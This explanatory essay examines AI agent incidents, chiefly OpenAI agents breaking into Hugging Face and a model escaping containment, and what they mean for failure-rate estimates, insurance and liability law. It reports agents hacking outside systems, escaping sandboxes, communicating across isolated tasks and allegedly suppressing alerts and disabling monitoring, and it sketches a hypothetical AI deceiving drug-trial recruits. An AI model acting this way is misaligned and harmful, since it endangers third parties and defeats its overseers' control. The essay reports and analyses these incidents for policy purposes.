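Wijk and colleagues established a lot in six days at OpenAI's offices, using about 1,300 transcripts and over a million message board entries. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though some of the attacking agents were copies of that model, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The agreed scope also left out most of what a decision to restart depends on: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own report gives the full account from before the attack to the days after it. The outside investigation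 is excellent evidence that the break-in was serious, but people who want to know whether it was safe to restart have to rely mainly on OpenAI.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced the first pause. Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each job separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, both because of the break-in and because early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

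OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. This is a sensible way to collect evidence at lower risk, although small runs can't reveal problems that appear only at full scale. The company also strengthened isolation, so that one breach would not be enough to reach the internet, and began monitoring all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

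Under the new rules, if a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Nobody has to show that the behaviour is common, or even that it definitely happened. But a developer does need to know the rate of false alarms to make such a rule workable. If five alerts a week each stopped a run for four hours, the run would lose about 12% of its time, and managers would be tempted to weaken the rule. The monitors also read the models' written reasoning, which is not always an accurate guide to a model's goals (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

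On 20 September, soon after the new measures took effect, a research model found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot outside its training environment. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI judged the event less severe than the earlier ones, but paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed.

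The August changes had partly worked. The monitors caught the escape quickly, but the containment failed. The model also escaped even though its training had been penalising this kind of escape. OpenAI decided to begin a new run with more alignment training rather than restart the old one, which makes sense if the old run had produced a model inclined to escape.

OpenAI set out stricter conditions for training both before and after it resumed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Campbell (2026) reported the decision to take frontier training offline in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's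 strongest models to attack the new containment. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

Having attackers search for holes in containment is more useful for judging it than estimating how often models try to escape. But once the holes they find are closed, a clean result shows only that those attackers can't find any more, and the next model may be better at finding them.

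### Do the incidents refute earlier low estimates?

A serious incident does not necessarily show that a low estimate of a behaviour's rate was wrong. The estimate may have been right, but the number of runs so large that even a rare behaviour was likely to occur. The deployment distribution may have changed, so that dangerous conditions became more common. Or the estimate may have been too low because the tests missed the behaviour.

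Imagine that a developer recorded 10 million runs last year. In 10,000 of them the model had an impossible task and an open internet connection, and the developer found one break-in. This year it finds five. The record of total runs would look different under each explanation:

| Explanation | Runs this year | Runs with the dangerous conditions | Break-ins a better search of last year's runs would find |
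|---|---|---|---|
| Rate right, volume large | 50 million | 50,000 | About 1 |
| Distribution changed | 10 million | 50,000 | About 1 |
| Tests and monitors missed it | 10 million | 10,000 | About 5 |

If neither the volume nor the conditions have changed, and a better search of last year's runs still finds only one break-in, the new model may be more dangerous than the old one, or the difference may be chance, since the numbers are so small. Running both models through the same scenarios would help settle which.

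There is good evidence that the tests missed the behaviour in Mythos 5. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it built one, the same model failed most of the time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had not caught, so the company paused access and built new tests.

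The Hugging Face break-in looks more like a mixture. Launching tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days, created conditions that a test of one agent wouldn't reproduce. But agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so part of the problem could have been found before July.

The incidents show that a low rate of this behavior among customers can't be assumed to apply inside a developer's own test systems. The rate in ordinary chat or office work may still be low. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way when nobody has asked them to carry out a cyberattack, and its released models have safeguards that were switched off for these tests.

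To tell the explanations apart, a developer would have to record the total number of runs and, for each one, the model version, the tools and network access, whether the task was solvable, how long the run lasted, which other agents could reach the same systems, which safeguards were on, and whether a monitor read the transcript. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, so it could supply the total. The details of each run are harder to reconstruct afterwards. Anthropic's first search missed its fourth incident because it overlooked a set of runs that had internet access.

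## What do insurers need to know?

A full count of runs and failures would also help insurers, who have to put a price on failures before they happen. They start from the *pure premium*, the average yearly cost of claims on one policy:

pure premium = claim frequency × average claim size

This is an expected loss that counts claims instead of failures. The insurer then adds *loadings* for its expenses, for the chance that its estimates are wrong, and for the capital it must hold to survive a bad year.

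### Two insurers with the same average

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies to companies that use AI agents. Each policy has a 2% chance per year of a $250,000 claim, so the pure premium is $5,000 and total claims average $5 million a year.

If the agents fail independently, about 20 claims arrive each year. The insurer would get more than 32 claims in fewer than 1 year in 200, so $8 million would cover the claims in nearly any year. Pure premiums supply $5 million of this, and capital has to supply the other $3 million.

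Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same AI model, which fails everywhere in one year out of 50. The average cost is still $5 million a year, but in the bad year all 1,000 companies claim and the insurer owes $250 million. If investors want an extra 10% a year for putting their capital at risk, the two insurers have to charge very different prices.

| | Independent failures | One shared model |
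|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $5 million | $5 million |
| Most common kind of year | About 20 claims | No claims |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | $8 million | $250 million |
| Capital needed on top of pure premiums | $3 million | $245 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital, per policy | $300 | $24,500 |
| Premium before other loadings | $5,300 | $29,500 |

The pure premium depends on a prevalence estimate, but most of the premium for the shared model comes from the size of the worst year's losses. An *underwriter*, who decides which risks to insure and at what price, therefore needs to know both how often failures happen and how they are connected.

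Past claims are a poor guide to this. The insurer with the shared model has an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim. Someone who then treated those 10,000 policy-years as independent would use the rule of three to put the yearly claim frequency below 3 in 10,000, when it is 2 in 100.

*Accumulation risk* is the danger that one cause will produce claims on many policies. To measure it, insurers estimate a *probable maximum loss*, the largest loss they expect at a stated probability, such as 1 year in 200. This loss is $8 million for the first insurer above and $250 million for the second.

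A probable maximum loss can be badly misleading if a disaster is slightly rarer than the stated level. If the shared model failed once in 300 years instead of once in 50, the 1-in-200 loss would be zero, even though the insurer could still owe $250 million. So insurers also need to estimate what specific disasters would cost, however unlikely they seem.

An insurer can limit accumulation without knowing the exact odds. It could agree to pay at most $50 million for any one event, which would give each of the 1,000 companies $50,000 towards its $250,000 loss. Or it could spread its policies evenly over three models that fail independently. One model's failure would then cost about $83 million, and all three would fail in the same year only once in 125,000 years on average.

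Spreading the policies may be hard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures and certifies AI agents, produced the report with staff of insurers, universities and AI developers. The insurer also has to know which model each customer uses. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), insurers usually can't see this, or whether the controls a customer describes exist.

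Failures can also be correlated across models from different companies. One attack might work on many models, or a court might rule that something thousands of companies do with AI is illegal. Stress-testing a model wouldn't show how many policies such a ruling would affect.

### What an underwriter can learn from a stress test

Suppose testers try to make an office agent delete a customer's database in 100 scenarios, all of which give it administrator rights and a nearly full disk. The agent deletes the database in 40 of them. An underwriter who used 40% as the claim frequency would charge a pure premium of $100,000, which is 20 times too high if the true frequency is 2%.

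To get from the test to a claim frequency, the underwriter needs three more numbers. Say the customer runs 10,000 tasks a year, 1 task in 10,000 has the dangerous conditions, and 5% of deletions lead to a claim because the customer can restore the rest from backups. Then:

claims per year = 10,000 × 1/10,000 × 40% × 5% = 2%

The 40% is the only figure the test supplied, but the test also identified the conditions that matter, which is probably more useful to the underwriter. The policy could exclude losses from agents with administrator rights, or require offline backups. If backups cut the share of deletions that lead to a claim from 5% to 0.5%, the pure premium falls from $5,000 to $500, and the insurer can offer a large discount to customers who keep them.

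Trout and colleagues want insurers to use performance test results to help set prices. They argue that AI changes too fast for insurers to wait for years of claims. The length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months, they say, and customers will have switched to another model by the time an insurer has good data on the old one.

This is a strong argument for testing, but tests are better for comparing customers than for setting the overall price. If one agent fails a realistic test twice as often as another, the insurer can reasonably charge its owner more. The comparison can't show whether the two pure premiums should be $500 and $1,000 or $5,000 and $10,000. To determine that, the insurer still needs some claims, or a measurement of how often the test conditions occur in customers' work.

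Insurers need to compare customers because the riskiest are the keenest to buy, a problem called *adverse selection*. If half the companies have a 1% claim frequency and half have 3%, a pure premium of $5,000 covers the average. But the lower-risk companies should pay only $2,500, and if they leave, the insurer will collect $5,000 from each remaining customer and pay out $7,500 on average.

The insurer also needs to track how much each customer uses AI. AIUC estimated from rough indexes of public data that, from 2023 to 2025, AI incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, though Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. If one customer's use and failure rate followed the same pattern, its claims would still double each year, and an insurer that tracked only the failure rate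 might cut the premium instead of doubling it.

### Where the losses have fallen so far

In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND looked for evidence of losses in incident databases, court records and the policy wordings that insurers file with state regulators. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that 599 of the 713 public incidents involving generative AI (84%) concerned misinformation or deepfakes. Of the 249 lawsuits, however, 150 (60%) alleged that developers had infringed intellectual property or trained their models improperly.

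An insurer covering ordinary companies that use agents can't learn much from either figure. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) notes that companies that deploy AI rarely appear in these data. That could mean their agents rarely cause harm, or that companies fix the damage quietly and nobody reports it. Like other incident counts, the count of 713 also has no denominator, so insurers can't calculate a claim frequency from it.

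The study is more useful for deciding which policies AI losses might fall under. Deepfakes can be very expensive even for companies that don't use AI. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after criminals impersonated its executives on video calls. Rosanes (2026) explains in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that a claim like this could involve crime, cyber and fraud cover, and that insurers might argue over whether the employee made the transfer voluntarily.

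The most common incidents may not be the ones that cost the most. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence to underwriters, coded 357 incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. She found that harmful outputs were a small share of the incidents but a disproportionate share of the most severe ones. She also judged that no standard cybersecurity control would have helped in 329 (92%) of the incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*). For example, checking a user's identity can't show that an authorised agent made a sensible decision.

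Kenneally's finding gives underwriters good reason to ask new questions, but the 92% is hard to apply to a particular customer. One of her sources was the AI Incident Database, which RAND also used. If her sample contained a similar share of deepfakes to RAND's, many of the incidents weren't failures of the victim's own systems, so it is unsurprising that the usual controls didn't help.

Average claim size is also uncertain because the largest claims seem to be growing. Trout and colleagues contrast an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with more recent lawsuits over deaths. The solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in its AI search summaries. Google may pay much less or nothing, but a single payment of $110 million would equal 440 claims of $250,000.

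### Exclusions and silence

Most insurance against AI losses is *silent cover*, provided by policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. According to AIUC's report, silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Insurers may have to pay for these losses even though they never charged for covering them.

Insurers whose policies don't mention AI can add wording that excludes AI losses. In January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk introduced optional wording that excludes injury, property damage and some other harms caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer Berkley filed an exclusion so broad that it applies to what a company's executives say about AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April.

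By the middle of the year, 2,369 exclusion records were in force across 49 states, but nobody seems to know what share of policies now exclude AI. Kenneally points out that an insurer may file an exclusion without ever applying it, so the count doesn't show that most companies have lost their cover. RAND also had no data on how many insurers had adopted Verisk's wording.

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are generally clarifying how their wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, and that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing theirs. Insurers usually write cyber policies with an intruder in mind. But if a company gives an agent access to its network to fix security holes, and the agent exploits one and exposes customers' data, there may have been no hacker and no unauthorised access. QBE says its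 cyber policies still cover losses when an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. If an agent working as designed makes an expensive decision, some insurers might not treat the result as a cyber loss.

The insurance broker Marsh opposes broad AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, told investors that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argued that when AI is just a new form of an old risk, it will be impossible to separate it from the other causes of a loss. For example, if an accountant uses AI to draft a tax return and then overlooks an error in it, the loss could be classed as an AI loss or as ordinary negligence. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad,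 but this objection seems right because an exclusion that nobody can apply consistently will mainly produce disputes.

Doyle also mentioned "very limited claim activity to date", which is a weaker argument. The lack of claims is decent evidence that ordinary, independent failures haven't been very expensive, but almost no evidence about accumulation, because an insurer whose clients share one model would usually see no claims either. Doyle did say that Marsh wants to better understand how AI risks aggregate.

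A narrower exclusion would deal with much of this. Trout and colleagues suggest that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the model, while explicitly covering other AI losses. Insurers could then use frequencies to price the independent failures and avoid a bad year they can't afford. But without detailed logs, nobody may be able to prove whether the supplier or the customer caused a failure. The exclusion also only moves the accumulation risk to the customers, who would all suffer uninsured losses in the same year.

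### Is AI really uninsurable?

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing liability policies cover much of it without mentioning AI, and they expect explicit AI insurance to start small and grow, as cyber insurance did.

There are signs that AI insurance is growing. Munich Re covers losses from underperforming models, and in June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy. But CSIS reports that limits on specialist products reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Generative AI currently fails three of the nine tests in a standard framework for judging whether a risk is insurable: maximum possible loss, loss frequency and equal access to information. Better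 prevalence estimates would help with loss frequency but wouldn't reduce the maximum possible loss.

Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about frequent, limited losses, such as wrong invoices and bad advice. There is less reason for confidence about catastrophes, because cyber insurers have had trouble for decades with accumulation, where one event causes losses on many policies at once.

AI developers already have trouble buying enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in coverage. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company warned in its IPO filing that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

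### Who would pay for a catastrophe?

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion and almost none above that. For comparison, they put American losses from the 11 September 2001 attacks at roughly $150 billion in today's money. They propose drawing on several sources of money in turn, each paying only when the previous one runs out.

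Private insurance would cover losses first. A *mutual*, an insurer that the AI developers own together, might cover losses too large for private insurance. American nuclear operators set up a mutual after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, along with a body that inspects plants and shares incident data. Serious incidents then fell sharply. Developers know more about AI than any insurer, and having to pay for each other's failures would give them a reason to inspect each other. But they are competitors with secrets to protect, and there are far fewer of them than reactors.

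*Catastrophe bonds* would bring in outside investors, who receive interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. To price a bond, investors need an estimate of how often that disaster will happen. On a $1 billion bond, a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster justifies $1 million a year of extra interest, and a 5% chance justifies $50 million. If experts can't narrow that range, investors will probably demand interest near the top of it or refuse to buy.

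The government would be at the top. The main argument for planning this in advance is that governments tend to pay for the largest disasters anyway. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers abruptly stopped covering terrorism, which froze large construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues imagine, but do not forecast, an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage that wipes out several trillion dollars of economic output, partly because insurers withdraw in the same way.

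The main argument against government cover is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when someone else pays for the consequences. If taxpayers cover everything above $50 billion for free, a $500 billion disaster costs a developer and its insurers no more than a $50 billion one, so the developer has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger one. The government could charge for the cover, but it would have the same difficulty setting a price as the bond investors.

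Insurance could also be made compulsory, as *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends for certain AI applications, together with strict liability for some harms, under which the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Without insurance, a developer has little financial reason to worry about the part of a loss that it could never pay. A mandate would help fix that and ensure that victims get paid. But if insurers won't sell the required cover, a mandate amounts to a ban. If they will sell only up to $50 million of cover, lawmakers have to choose between requiring far too little for a catastrophe and requiring more than anyone can buy. CSIS is also uneasy about private insurers setting public safety standards, because voters can't remove insurers and insurers need only consider their own losses.

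CSIS prefers a federal backstop that Congress would prepare now and introduce in stages, after building an incident database to supply the missing data on how often incidents occur. The backstop would be modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, which requires each reactor operator to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute afterwards, up to a limit.

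Collecting the money after a catastrophe has an advantage for AI, because nobody has to estimate how often catastrophes happen to set the price. Insurers still need worst-case evidence to judge whether the members could pay. If five developers split a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe $20 billion, perhaps just after the disaster had destroyed much of their market value.

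## What do courts need to know?

Whoever provides the money for AI losses, someone has to decide which ones a developer owes. Often that will be a court applying *tort law*, which lets people sue those who injured them or damaged their property. Courts need failure rates less than insurers do. A rate can matter when a court decides whether a developer was careless, since that seems to depend on how likely the harm was. But the court is looking back at one event, and a rate is little help with several of the other questions it has to answer.

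The usual claim is *negligence*. The victim has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care (a *breach*), and so caused their loss.

### Could the developer have seen it coming?

A harm is *foreseeable* if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have expected that this general kind of harm could happen. An existence proof is often enough to show this. Suppose a developer publishes a stress test in which its office agent deleted a database in 40 of 100 scenarios. If the agent later deletes a customer's database, the developer can hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

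A warning about one person can also make a harm foreseeable. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous. If she is right, it doesn't matter how common users like him are. OpenAI responded that it has kept improving how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards real-world support.

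### Should the developer have done more?

Car crashes are foreseeable, but not everyone who drives is negligent. The court also has to decide whether the developer should have taken some further precaution. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A defendant owes a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the loss, L:

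B < P × L

Suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 a year and would prevent a $50 million loss. If the chance of the loss is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $50,000 and the developer has no duty to adopt the safeguard. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $500,000 and the developer does.

The published stress test doesn't give P, because P also depends on how often the dangerous conditions occur. If the agent deletes the database 40% of the time under those conditions, P is 1 in 100 per year for a customer who meets them once in 40 years, and 1 in 1,000 per year for one who meets them once in 400 years. With the same test result, the developer is negligent in the first case but not in the second.

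So the common view is right about this question, though the court only needs to know whether P is above 1 in 250, the point at which the safeguard pays for itself. If one expert witness put P at 1 in 50 and another put it at 1 in 200, the developer would have owed the safeguard on either figure. If the safeguard were a $2,000 change to the agent's permissions, the developer would owe it if P were above 1 in 25,000.

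The court also needs to know how well the safeguard works. If it would prevent only a quarter of the losses, then at 1 in 100 it would save $125,000 a year, and the developer would no longer have a duty to adopt it.

Real courts rarely do this arithmetic. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that they ask much narrower questions. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

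Weil expects the same in AI cases. If a developer did all the standard training, red-teaming and evaluation, and a criminal then got past the safeguards and ran a huge scam, the developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a 2024 summary of his academic work, he adds that current law requires victims to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that they can't win by arguing that the developer should not have built or released the system.

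If Weil is right, neither an alarming stress test nor a high failure rate is enough to win a case when nobody knows of a good precaution. Plaintiffs can point to more precautions now than when he wrote. A victim of a future break-in could argue that the developer should have cut its tests off from the internet, as OpenAI and Anthropic have since done.

### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove a breach. American courts apply it to *abnormally dangerous activities*, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. If a tiger bites a neighbour, its owner has to pay, however good the fence was. Weil wants courts to treat developing powerful, poorly understood AI systems the same way.

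In the example above, a developer that skipped the $200,000 safeguard when P was 1 in 1,000 would not be negligent, so the victim would bear the $50 million loss. Under strict liability the developer would pay for the loss, but it still wouldn't buy the safeguard, because an average of $50,000 a year in damages is cheaper. The developer would, however, have to estimate P instead of the court, which seems better because developers know far more about their systems than judges do. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to consider precautions that a court would never ask about, such as waiting a year.

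A court would still need some idea of frequency to decide whether strict liability applies. The activity has to be uncommon and create a highly significant risk even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. A victim could cite serious incidents at careful companies, and the developer could respond with the very large number of uses that hurt nobody. The victim's case looks stronger for training frontier models, which only a few companies do, than for using a chatbot, which is common.

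Victims can also claim that a product was defective. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims of defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Adam Raine's parents filed it after he died by suicide at 16, following long conversations with ChatGPT. In design cases, American courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible and worth its cost, which is similar to Hand's comparison. Failure-to-warn claims depend more on what the company knew, or should have known, about the danger.

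Plaintiffs tend to plead several theories at once because each one requires different proof. Florida's attorney general, for example, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims. OpenAI has responded to similar suits from several states by saying that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

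### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes it easier to prove that software was defective. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old directive still covers products released on or before that date. The new directive originally said "after 9 December", which would have left products released on the 9th under neither directive. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

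The directive counts software as a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. The directive sets no threshold failure rate, so a product can be defective even if it fails only once in a million uses. A product that fails more often might not be defective if nobody was entitled to expect better.

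Suppose a personal assistant deletes a customer's family photographs. She can't see the developer's logs or test results, so proving a defect would ordinarily be very hard. The directive helps her in several ways:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
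- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
- If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

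The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. Its own staff's failure to look is no excuse, because the test is whether the defect was discoverable. The defence would probably fail if an outside researcher had already published a stress test showing the defect. Member states can remove the defence, within limits.

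However, only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and it doesn't cover damage to property or data used solely for professional purposes. If the office agent destroyed a company's payments database, the company would have to sue under another law.

### What caused this particular loss?

In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the loss would probably not have happened if the developer had taken proper care. A failure rate across all customers usually can't show this. Even if an AI agent deletes databases fairly often, an employee may have deleted the victim's database.

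Rates can help show whether an agent caused a loss when there is no direct evidence. Suppose that each year 2 in 10,000 companies that don't use the agent lose a database, compared with 5 in 10,000 similar companies that do use it. The agent then accounts for about 3 of every 5 losses among its users, so there is a 60% chance that it caused any particular one. American courts have sometimes accepted this reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals. If only 3 in 10,000 users lost a database, the chance would be 33% and the victim would probably lose the case. But a complete log of the agent's actions would be much better evidence than these rates.

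The rate at which a model attacks in the specific circumstances of a case may be more useful to a court. In the UK AI Security Institute's reruns of Claude Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project, telling the model not to attack usually stopped it. If a court had to decide whether such an instruction would have prevented the attack, those reruns would be strong evidence that it would have.

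Causation is much harder to prove when the chain of events is long. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes details of a model. The details help other developers catch up, and the leading companies, under pressure, release a product carelessly. If that product hurts someone, the victim could not plausibly sue the first company, even though publishing the details increased the risk.

### California's suit against OpenAI

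On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance (roughly, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its safety) and doesn't cite negligence. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky.

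Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards from its experimental models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing his investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations.

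OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently to address the problem since the break-in, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. It had also cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office, he said.

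Pusateri's first point could help either side. If every lab has the problem, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but it would also have a harder time arguing that the danger was a surprise.

According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. We can't calculate a rate without the number of tests, but for foreseeability the dates matter more. Ten losses of control before July would be good evidence that OpenAI should have expected the attack, but losses after the attack would not be evidence of that, even if there were 80 of them.

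Frequency does matter for the order Bonta wants, because the order would apply to future testing. A judge deciding how far to restrict OpenAI's testing would want to know how often agents still escape under the new safeguards, how much damage they could do, and whether a milder order would be enough. For civil penalties, the court needs to count the violations, because California's unfair competition law sets a maximum penalty for each one.

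### Does liability discourage testing?

Much of Bonta's case comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. He cites the company's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, its October report that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company might conclude that the company should run fewer tests, or at least keep fewer written records.

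This worry is weakest when the developer can fix what it finds. If it discovers a hazard and buys the $200,000 safeguard, its records show that it took care. But if nobody knows how to fix the hazard, the test mainly creates evidence for a future plaintiff. That's a bad incentive, because other people most need to hear about the hazards that have no known fix. Punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, strengthen this incentive. They generally require malice or recklessness, and a company that knew of a danger and carried on looks more reckless than one that never checked.

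Strict liability removes much of a developer's incentive to stay ignorant of hazards. The developer must compensate victims whether or not it knew of the hazard, so ignorance saves it no money, and a test might help it prevent the loss. Negligence law also covers dangers that a company should have known about, so failing to run an ordinary test can itself be a breach of duty. But negligence law does less to encourage unusual tests, which are often the most informative.

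Disclosure duties stop a company from hiding bad results but don't require it to look for any. The EU's rule, for instance, covers only evidence the defendant already has. A company that never ran the test has nothing to disclose, so the law also has to require testing.

Lawmakers could also create a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects companies from some liability if they meet stated conditions. American federal courts already don't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that owners aren't afraid to make them. A similar rule could keep a developer's own safety tests out of court. If the rule were too broad, though, a company could find a serious hazard, do nothing and still keep the evidence from the jury. A better rule would protect only companies that promptly report what they find and take reasonable steps to deal with it.

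Some companies would prefer to tie liability to best practice. According to Weil, Anthropic told California lawmakers in 2024 that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices and that shortfall materially contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objects that AI safety is an unsolved problem, so the best available practices may not be good enough. A developer could follow all of them and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid.

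### Making companies pay for near misses

Compensation can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases. It therefore proposes charging companies for the risk earlier, through punitive damages when a smaller incident shows that a company was risking an uninsurable catastrophe.

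His example is an AI system running a drug trial. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate them. It would also pay for deploying a system that deceives people to reach its goals, because a similar but more cautious system might have behaved well until it could do something far worse.

The right amount depends on how many such warning shots occur for each catastrophe:

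punitive damages per warning shot = harm from the catastrophe ÷ warning shots per catastrophe

If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and there are 1,000 warning shots for each one, every warning shot should cost the company $10 billion. If there are only 10, each should cost $1 trillion, which no company could pay. A developer that could pay at most $50 billion, including its insurance, would face the full cost of the risk only if there were at least 200 warning shots per catastrophe.

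The formula requires the court to estimate only a ratio between two frequencies, not the yearly probability of a catastrophe. That ratio is about as hard to estimate as the probability, because nobody has seen the catastrophe. Weil accepts that courts would need better methods and wants technical safety researchers to develop them. He also thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change, since there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that didn't happen.

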